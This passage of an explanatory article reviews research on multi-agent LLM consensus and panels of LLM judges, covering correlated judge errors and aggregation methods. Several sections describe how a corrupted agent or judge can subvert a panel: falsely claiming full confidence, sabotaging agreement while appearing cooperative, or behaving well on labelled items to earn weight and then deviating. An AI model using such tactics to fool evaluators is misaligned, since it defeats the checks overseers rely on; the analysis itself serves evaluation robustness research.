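The "malicious" agents were weaker models. In one version, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. Nobody told the weaker models to mislead, so their answers were honest but wrong more often. The tests used ten arithmetic word problems and ten questions about safe behaviour, chosen because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

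When all seven agents could communicate, their average accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 70% to 90%. But an average of 70% means about five of the seven agents were right, on average, before they communicated. Even if GPT-4o-mini got every problem right, the six supposedly malicious agents would still have been right 65% of the time. On the safety questions, the method raised average accuracy only from 26% to 30%.

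The most striking result came from a second version, which used LLaMA 3.1 8B as the honest agent and six copies of the older LLaMA 3 8B. Accuracy rose from 14.3%, or one agent in seven, to 100% on both sets of questions. Zheng and colleagues used a classifier to estimate confidence in this version, instead of having the agents report their own. They trained it on examples labelled right or wrong to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right. The classifier was correct for about 85% of arithmetic answers and 93 to 95% of safety answers in separate tests.

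The limit of one half applies to rules that use only the values, when corrupted participants can imitate honest ones. Neither condition holds here. The classifier adds outside information about which answers are correct, much like the trusted inputs that can be used to pick the right candidate from a list. An agent can also check an arithmetic answer by reworking the problem, which isn't possible for a judge's score on an essay. Unlike an adversary, the weaker models didn't try to appear confident.

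The method can succeed with six weak agents out of seven, but if agents report their own confidence, one corrupted agent can make it fail, as with a plain average. Suppose six honest agents answer 42 with a confidence of 0.9, and one corrupted agent answers 17 with a confidence of 1. In the first stage, all six honest agents adopt 17.

### One false claim of full confidence

Lee and colleagues tested this weakness. Their groups usually had four strong honest models, two weak honest models and one adversary, which gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1. They compared confidence-weighted consensus with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others claim about themselves. After giving an initial answer, each agent repeats these steps for six rounds:

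1. Send its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Score each neighbour's answer, and its own, by judging how likely it is to be correct.
3. Of the answers that score lower than its own, drop up to F of the lowest.
4. Write a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores.

F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours the method should withstand. Lee and colleagues set it to 3 because they count weak honest agents as unreliable. If no more than F neighbours are unreliable, every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring reliable answer it considered. This is the rank-counting argument for the trimmed mean, applied to the agent's own judgements, so it does not protect the agent if those judgements are wrong.

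The table shows the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they communicated, with every agent connected to every other. The average includes the adversary, which is almost always wrong, so it could reach only about 86% even if the other six agents were always right. The last row has four strong agents and three adversaries, so its maximum is about 57%.

| Questions | Strong and weak models | Confidence-weighted consensus | Self-Anchored Consensus |
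|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 problems from MATH | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 500 problems from MATH | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 61.9% → 0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6 Sol, no weak models | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

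Under confidence-weighted consensus, the six honest agents went from about 24 right answers on the 30 commonsense questions to about five. The sample is small, but the drop is too large to be chance, and accuracy also fell on every other set of questions. On the 100 MATH problems, the method raised the weak agents' accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered the strong agents' accuracy from 81% to 50%.

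The tests are less informative about how well Self-Anchored Consensus works, because the simulated attack was a false claim of confidence, which this method ignores by design. To defeat the method, an adversary would write a convincing argument for a wrong answer, so that the other agents gave it a high score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of adversarial behaviour. They also warn that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers from its neighbours and never correct its own mistake.

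A majority vote on the initial answers would have been a useful baseline. On HMMT-25, the four strong agents among the seven began with every answer right, so a vote without any communication would have scored 100%. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right on 93.3% of the problems. The exchange also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote.

Communication sometimes helped. On the 500 MATH problems, the weak agents improved from 42% to 55% and the strong agents from 68% to 72%. But on the 30 commonsense questions, the weak agents went from 77% to 80% and the strong agents from 83% to 82%. The main benefit there was avoiding the collapse that the other method caused.

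Adding more adversaries had little effect in a smaller test on 30 MATH problems. In groups of seven, with four strong agents and one to three adversaries, a majority of the honest agents gave the right answer on 83 to 97% of the problems. In a group of nine, with six strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, the range was 87 to 90%. All these tests used questions with a single correct answer, so they provide little evidence about agents that score essays or state preferences.

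### Groups that never reach a decision

Agents may also fail to settle on any answer. Berdoz and colleagues tested this with a game that has no right answer and gives agents no reason to prefer one result to another. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent proposes a number and explains its choice to all the others, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop or after 50 rounds. It counts as a success only if all honest agents end with the same number and one of them started with it.

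The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two open-weight models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Of 600 runs without corrupted agents, only 41.6% succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Telling the agents that some of them might be malicious made agreement harder, even though none were. The larger model's success rate was 59.1% with this warning. Without it, the success rate was 75.4% and the agents took about half as long to agree.

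Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four corrupted agents to a group of eight honest ones, all using the larger model, and ran each setting 25 times. They told the corrupted agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Groups succeeded less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and in some settings every run timed out. Groups rarely stopped with an invalid result.

Each of these adversaries had to send the same message to everyone, so all agents saw the same list of proposals. This made the adversaries weaker than the ones in the classical theory. In the runs without corrupted agents, a short program could have reached a valid agreement as soon as the agents had shared their starting numbers, for example by choosing the lowest. The agents often failed because they had to work out a common procedure through conversation. A panel can avoid this problem by using the models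 only to supply scores and ordinary code to combine them.

The results may not apply to stronger models. Berdoz and colleagues used two fairly small models from one family and one adversarial strategy. The task has no correct answer, so it doesn't show whether agents would agree more easily when they can check a proposal. Even a program that always reaches agreement could choose a corrupted agent's number, which would be invalid under the game's rules.

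## What if the honest judges make the same mistakes?

Judges can make the same mistake even when nobody has corrupted them. A single bad answer can also corrupt many judges at once. The table separates three problems that look alike because the judges agree on a wrong score in each.

| Problem | Example | Do more judges help? | Do more answers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise | Several judges misread the same ambiguous sentence | Up to a limit | Yes, when estimating a model's average score |
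| Shared bias | Every judge adds a point for length | No | No |
| Simultaneous corruption | One oddly formatted answer makes every parser fail | No | Not if such answers stay equally common |

### Effective panel size

Suppose each of n judges has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two judges have correlation γ. The variance of the panel's average combines n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of γσ²:

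(1/n²) [ nσ² + n(n − 1)γσ² ] = (σ²/n) [ 1 + (n − 1)γ ].

An average of n_e independent judges has a variance of σ²/n_e. Setting the two equal gives the effective panel size:

n_e = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ).

With γ = 0.45, nine judges are equivalent to 9/4.6, or about two, independent judges, and three are equivalent to 1.6. As n grows, the equivalent number n_e approaches 1/γ, which is about 2.2 here, so even a thousand judges would do little better than nine.

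When judges' errors are correlated, the median also loses less precision relative to the average. Suppose every judge's error is the sum of a Gaussian error common to the panel and an independent Gaussian error. No rule in the table of simple rules can reduce the common part. With nine judges and γ = 0.45, the average has a variance of 0.51σ² and the median 0.54σ². The median's variance is 6% higher, compared with about 49% when all errors are independent.

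### A bias that every judge shares

The average, the median, the trimmed mean, median-of-means and the geometric median all move with their inputs. If T is any of these rules, adding b to every score adds b to the result:

T(x_1 + b, …, x_n + b) = T(x_1, …, x_n) + b.

If each honest score is y + b + e_i, where y is the true score, b the shared bias and e_i the judge's individual error, the combined score is y + b plus whatever remains of the individual errors. The same is true when b is a list of biases on several criteria.

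A robust rule can even be slightly less accurate than the average. Suppose the correct score is 6, but eight of nine judges add a point for length and give a 7. If the ninth gives a 6, the average is 6.89 and the median is 7, because the only accurate score is an outlier and the median limits its influence.

Some comparisons are still accurate when the judges share a bias. If the judges all score every answer one point too high, the difference between two models' average scores is still right. But if they add a point only to long answers, the model that writes more of them gains an unfair advantage, and scoring more answers doesn't remove it.

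### When one answer corrupts several judges

When three judges each fail independently on 10% of answers, the panel loses its honest majority on only 2.8% of them, as calculated earlier. If the judges always fail on the same answers, it loses its majority on 10%. With nine judges, the rate falls to 0.09% if failures are independent but stays at 10% if the judges always fail together. Text written into an answer to mislead its judges can make the whole panel fail on that answer.

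Real panels probably lie between these extremes. Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between their judges' failure indicators, which record whether each judge goes wrong on an answer. Three judges have a correlation of 0.5 if, for half of the answers, one random draw per answer decides whether they all fail, and they fail independently on the other half. If each judge fails on 10% of answers, at least two of the three fail on 6.4% of answers, compared with 2.8% if they always failed independently.

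### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. For these three datasets, 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority label as correct. In RewardBench, a judge chooses the better of two answers.

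Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and correlated these records for all 36 pairs of judges. To find out how accurate an independent panel would be, Kohli then simulated votes in which each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective panel size | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
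| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel fell short of the simulated panel of independent judges by 7 to 22 percentage points. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas the simulation predicted fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

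These shortfalls are probably somewhat too large. The simulation for the human-labelled datasets divided items into three levels of difficulty, by how much people disagreed about them, and treated all items within a level alike. But one item may mislead most judges while another at the same level misleads almost none, and an independent panel would usually get the first item wrong too. When Kohli used ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the gap on MNLI instead of 6.8%. The best single judge also has an unfair advantage in the table, because identifying it requires the correct labels.

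Ambiguous items explain only part of the correlation. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found an effective panel size of 4.0 to 5.8, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' outputs hardly affected the results. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation on MNLI to 0.456 and lowered the effective panel size to 1.94. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

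Acharya and colleagues report correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between pairs of judges on scoring tasks. If the judges' errors were this correlated, a panel of three would be worth only 1.2 to 1.5 independent judges. But correlations between raw scores can overstate the problem, because accurate judges also agree about which answers are good.

### Do models choose the same wrong answer?

When a question has several wrong options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often they don't, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions:

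| Collection | Models | Same answer when both are wrong | If wrong options were chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different developers. Replacing weak judges with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining errors more alike.

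Shared errors also bias evaluations systematically. Kim and colleagues had one model act as judge, using its own answers as the key for marking other models. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. They underestimated stronger models because they sometimes marked those models' correct answers wrong.

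Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options tempt almost everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead uses other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match. Across ten benchmarks, the 38 models it tested still shared more failures than this estimate predicted.

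Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to find judges that fail differently. They measured the similarity of two models' responses to open-ended prompts by compressing them together, since texts with similar patterns take less space that way. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference: shared failure was 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. The compression measure could help in choosing a panel, but even the pairs it rated least similar failed together more often than chance would predict.

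Asking one model many times is no substitute for independent judges. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered graduate-level questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. In an exploratory comparison, Ding also found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

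### Learning which judges to trust

If some judges are better than others, a panel can give their votes more weight. Dawid and Skene proposed a way to learn the weights without correct labels in 1979:

1. Guess the correct verdicts, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's error rates by comparing its votes with the guesses.
3. Use these error rates to calculate new probabilities for each verdict.
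4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

For yes-or-no verdicts, a judge that is right with probability a, whether the correct verdict is yes or no, gets a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy gets 0.41, so one 90% judge can outvote five 60% judges. These weights are optimal if the judges' errors are independent given the correct verdict. Otherwise, the method can overestimate the accuracy of judges that agree because they make the same mistakes.

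Suppose five honest judges are each right 70% of the time, independently, and two corrupted judges vote at random but always together. Majority voting is right for 75% of answers. If the Dawid–Skene method starts from those majority verdicts, it first estimates that the honest judges are right 70% of the time and the corrupted ones 72%, because two judges who vote together often decide the majority. It then gives the corrupted pair more weight, so its next verdicts match their votes more often and their estimated accuracy rises again. With enough answers, the method eventually treats their random votes as the truth and is right only 50% of the time.

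A median is protected as long as fewer than half of the judges are corrupted, and two out of seven is far below that limit. Two honest models that share enough errors could cause the same problem as two corrupted ones.

An attacker who controls only one judge can also exploit the weights. A judge that behaves well on a thousand easy answers may earn an estimated accuracy of 95% and a weight of 2.94. It can then outvote seven 60%-accurate judges on the one answer the attacker cares about. In an unweighted panel, it would have only one vote.

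Kohli found that the Dawid–Skene method raised accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%, which closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Kohli's statement that established methods close at most 11% of the gap comes from this result. But on MNLI, the method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels, gained only 0.2 points there.

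*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in both directions. The Dawid–Skene method beat majority voting by 10 points on a set of summaries, but on two datasets about better and safer answers it was about 55% accurate, compared with 70% for majority voting. A feedback loop like the one above could explain the drop, but the results don't establish the cause.

### Modelling what the judges share

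CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, assumes that hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is the quality of the answer, and the others are confounders such as its length. The version for numerical scores works as follows:

1. Calculate how the judges' scores vary together across many answers, and invert the resulting covariance matrix.
2. Split the inverse into two parts. One describes direct links between a few pairs of judges, and the other describes a small number of factors that affect many judges.
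3. Take the strongest of these factors as quality.
4. Estimate each answer's quality by weighting the judges according to how strongly that factor affects their scores.

A second version, for verdicts and preferences, divides the judges into three groups whose votes are independent once the hidden factors are known. It then recovers the factors from how the groups' votes vary together.

The third step is the weakest. If length influences the judges more than quality does, CARE will reward length unless someone checks the factor against human-scored answers. Corrupted judges could try to exploit this step by giving scores that match each other's but vary widely from answer to answer, so that their pattern becomes the strongest factor.

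CARE also has to tell the factors apart, and its proof for numerical scores assumes that they affect the judges in clearly different patterns. If the judges respond to length as uniformly as they respond to quality, the two patterns coincide and no analysis of the scores can separate them. A constant bias can't be detected either, because adding a point to every score doesn't change how the scores vary.

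Zhao and colleagues tested panels of 11 to 20 small models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On six scoring datasets, CARE reduced the average absolute error by 17% compared with averaging and by 13% compared with majority voting. The largest reduction was 26.8%, compared with majority voting on UltraFeedback. Plain averaging did much better than majority voting on that dataset, and CARE reduced the error by only 9% compared with averaging.

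On each of six datasets of verdicts and preferences, the second version was 1 to 13 points more accurate than averaging. The first version was less accurate than majority voting on three of the six. A user without labels therefore has to choose the right version based on what they know about the data.

Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, take a different approach. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply them to yes-or-no votes. If J_i is 1 when judge i votes yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes when the correct verdict is y is proportional to

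exp( Σ h_i J_i + Σ W_ij J_i J_j ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_i describes how readily judge i votes yes, and W_ij describes how much judges i and j tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on y, so the pattern of agreement can be evidence in itself.

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct and each of three judges is right 60% of the time. When the correct verdict is no, a shared misconception makes the second and third judges both vote yes on 35% of answers. When it is yes, they both vote yes on only 20% and split on the rest. The first judge's errors are independent of theirs. If the first judge votes no and the other two vote yes, the majority verdict is yes, and a calculation that assumes all three are independent gives yes a probability of 60%. The correct calculation compares 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 for no with 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 for yes,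 so the probability of no is 0.21 / 0.29, or about 72%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't always correct for shared mistakes. In some Ising models, every judge is right more often than wrong, yet a method that assumes the judges are independent still gets a fixed share of answers wrong, even with unlimited judges. The best method's error rate falls to zero as the number of judges grows.

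The price is a larger number of quantities to estimate. Six judges form 15 pairs, so the full model has 30 pair strengths, 15 for each correct verdict. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated them without labels, using a procedure that alternates between verdicts and judges as the Dawid–Skene method does. They used six judges and 1,000 to 3,000 training items per dataset:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising model, same pair strengths for yes and no | Full Ising model |
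|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

With a larger panel, Balasubramanian and colleagues later report 91%, 79% and 80% for the full model, compared with 82%, 69% and 74% for a weighted vote. The simpler Ising model did slightly better than the full one on summaries. None of the judges in these tests were deliberately corrupted. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention earlier work on adversarial annotators whose errors may be correlated in any way, but those methods rely on labelled data.

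BT-σ, Qian and colleagues' method for comparisons of two answers, models differences in reliability between judges rather than errors they share. It adds a noise level for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model and learns these levels together with the strengths of the answers. A judge whose preferences fit a single ranking gets a low noise level and more influence, while a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A gets a higher noise level.

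Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ on summaries and chatbot replies, and report that its rankings consistently matched human rankings better than averaging did. It also beat a method that used human labels to adjust each judge's confidence. The estimated noise levels closely tracked how often each judge contradicted itself. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that always prefers the longer answer, for example, never contradicts itself. If several judges do this, the method can learn to rank answers by length and give those judges the most weight. A corrupted judge can also gain influence this way, by consistently following a ranking of its own.

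### Can better aggregation overcome shared errors?

Kohli concludes that correlated judges are the bottleneck and that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel worth about two. Kohli extends this argument to CARE, citing its earlier version, *From Many Voices to One*, but did not test it. The gains reported for CARE and for Ising models seem to contradict this conclusion.

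Part of the difference comes from how the papers measure gains. Kohli compares an improvement with the gap to an ideal independent panel, while Zhao and colleagues compare it with the error of a simpler rule. Weighting judges by the correlations between their errors gave Kohli's largest improvement, raising accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1%. This closed 21% of the gap and reduced the error rate by 19%, about as much as CARE's average gain over averaging. Kohli left these weights out of the 11% figure because they were unstable. On AlphaNLI, they lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%.

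The panels also differ. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates on MNLI, between 28% and 36%, so giving more weight to the better ones could not help much. The small models in the CARE tests covered a wide range of sizes and probably differed more in quality. They also scored texts such as reviews and summaries, where length and style are plausible confounders.

Kohli's general argument is too strong in any case, because the formula for effective panel size assumes that every judge has the same weight. Suppose one judge gives y + b and another gives y + 2b, where b varies from answer to answer. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so the formula counts them as one judge. But doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives

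2(y + b) − (y + 2b) = y,

which is exactly right. If both judges give y + b, no weights can remove b. Better aggregation can therefore help when judges share an error to different degrees, provided that the method estimates those degrees correctly.

Such weights reduce robustness. If the first judge is corrupted and adds one point to its score, the weighted result moves by two points, while the plain average would move by half a point.

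### Judges that approve almost everything

If all the judges are biased in the same way, correcting the bias requires information from outside the panel. AICET studied such a bias in 14 language models, which judged each other's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback.

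To see how much this hides, take a judge that approves 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of a model's outputs are valid, the judge approves

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 75% = 93.9%

of them. If only 80% are valid, it still approves 91.8%. A drop of ten points in quality lowers the approval rate by about two.

The minority veto described earlier rejects an output if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. If judges with these error rates erred independently, the veto would catch 48% of invalid outputs and wrongly reject about 0.2% of valid ones, while a majority vote would catch only about 1% of invalid outputs. If all 14 judges always voted alike, both rules would catch 25%. The veto therefore helps only when some judges notice problems that the others miss.

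The right number of vetoes depends on the judges. Four would be too few for a panel that rejects many good answers, and without labels there is no reliable way to tell whether a panel does this.

AICET's second method uses labelled answers to estimate how often each judge approves valid and invalid outputs, and then corrects for it. For the single judge above, the share of valid outputs is

(approval rate − 75%) / (96% − 75%),

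which turns an approval rate of 93.9% back into 90%. With human labels for the outputs of five models, which took about 200 hours of work, the full method reduced the largest error in a model's estimated quality to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto.

The correction divides by 21%, which makes any error in the approval rate almost five times as large. It also assumes that each judge treats a new model's outputs as it treated the labelled ones. If the new model makes subtler mistakes and the judge approves 80% of them instead of 75%, a model with 90% valid outputs gets an approval rate of 94.4% and a corrected estimate of 92.4%. A corrupted judge could exploit this assumption by behaving normally on the labelled outputs and differently afterwards.
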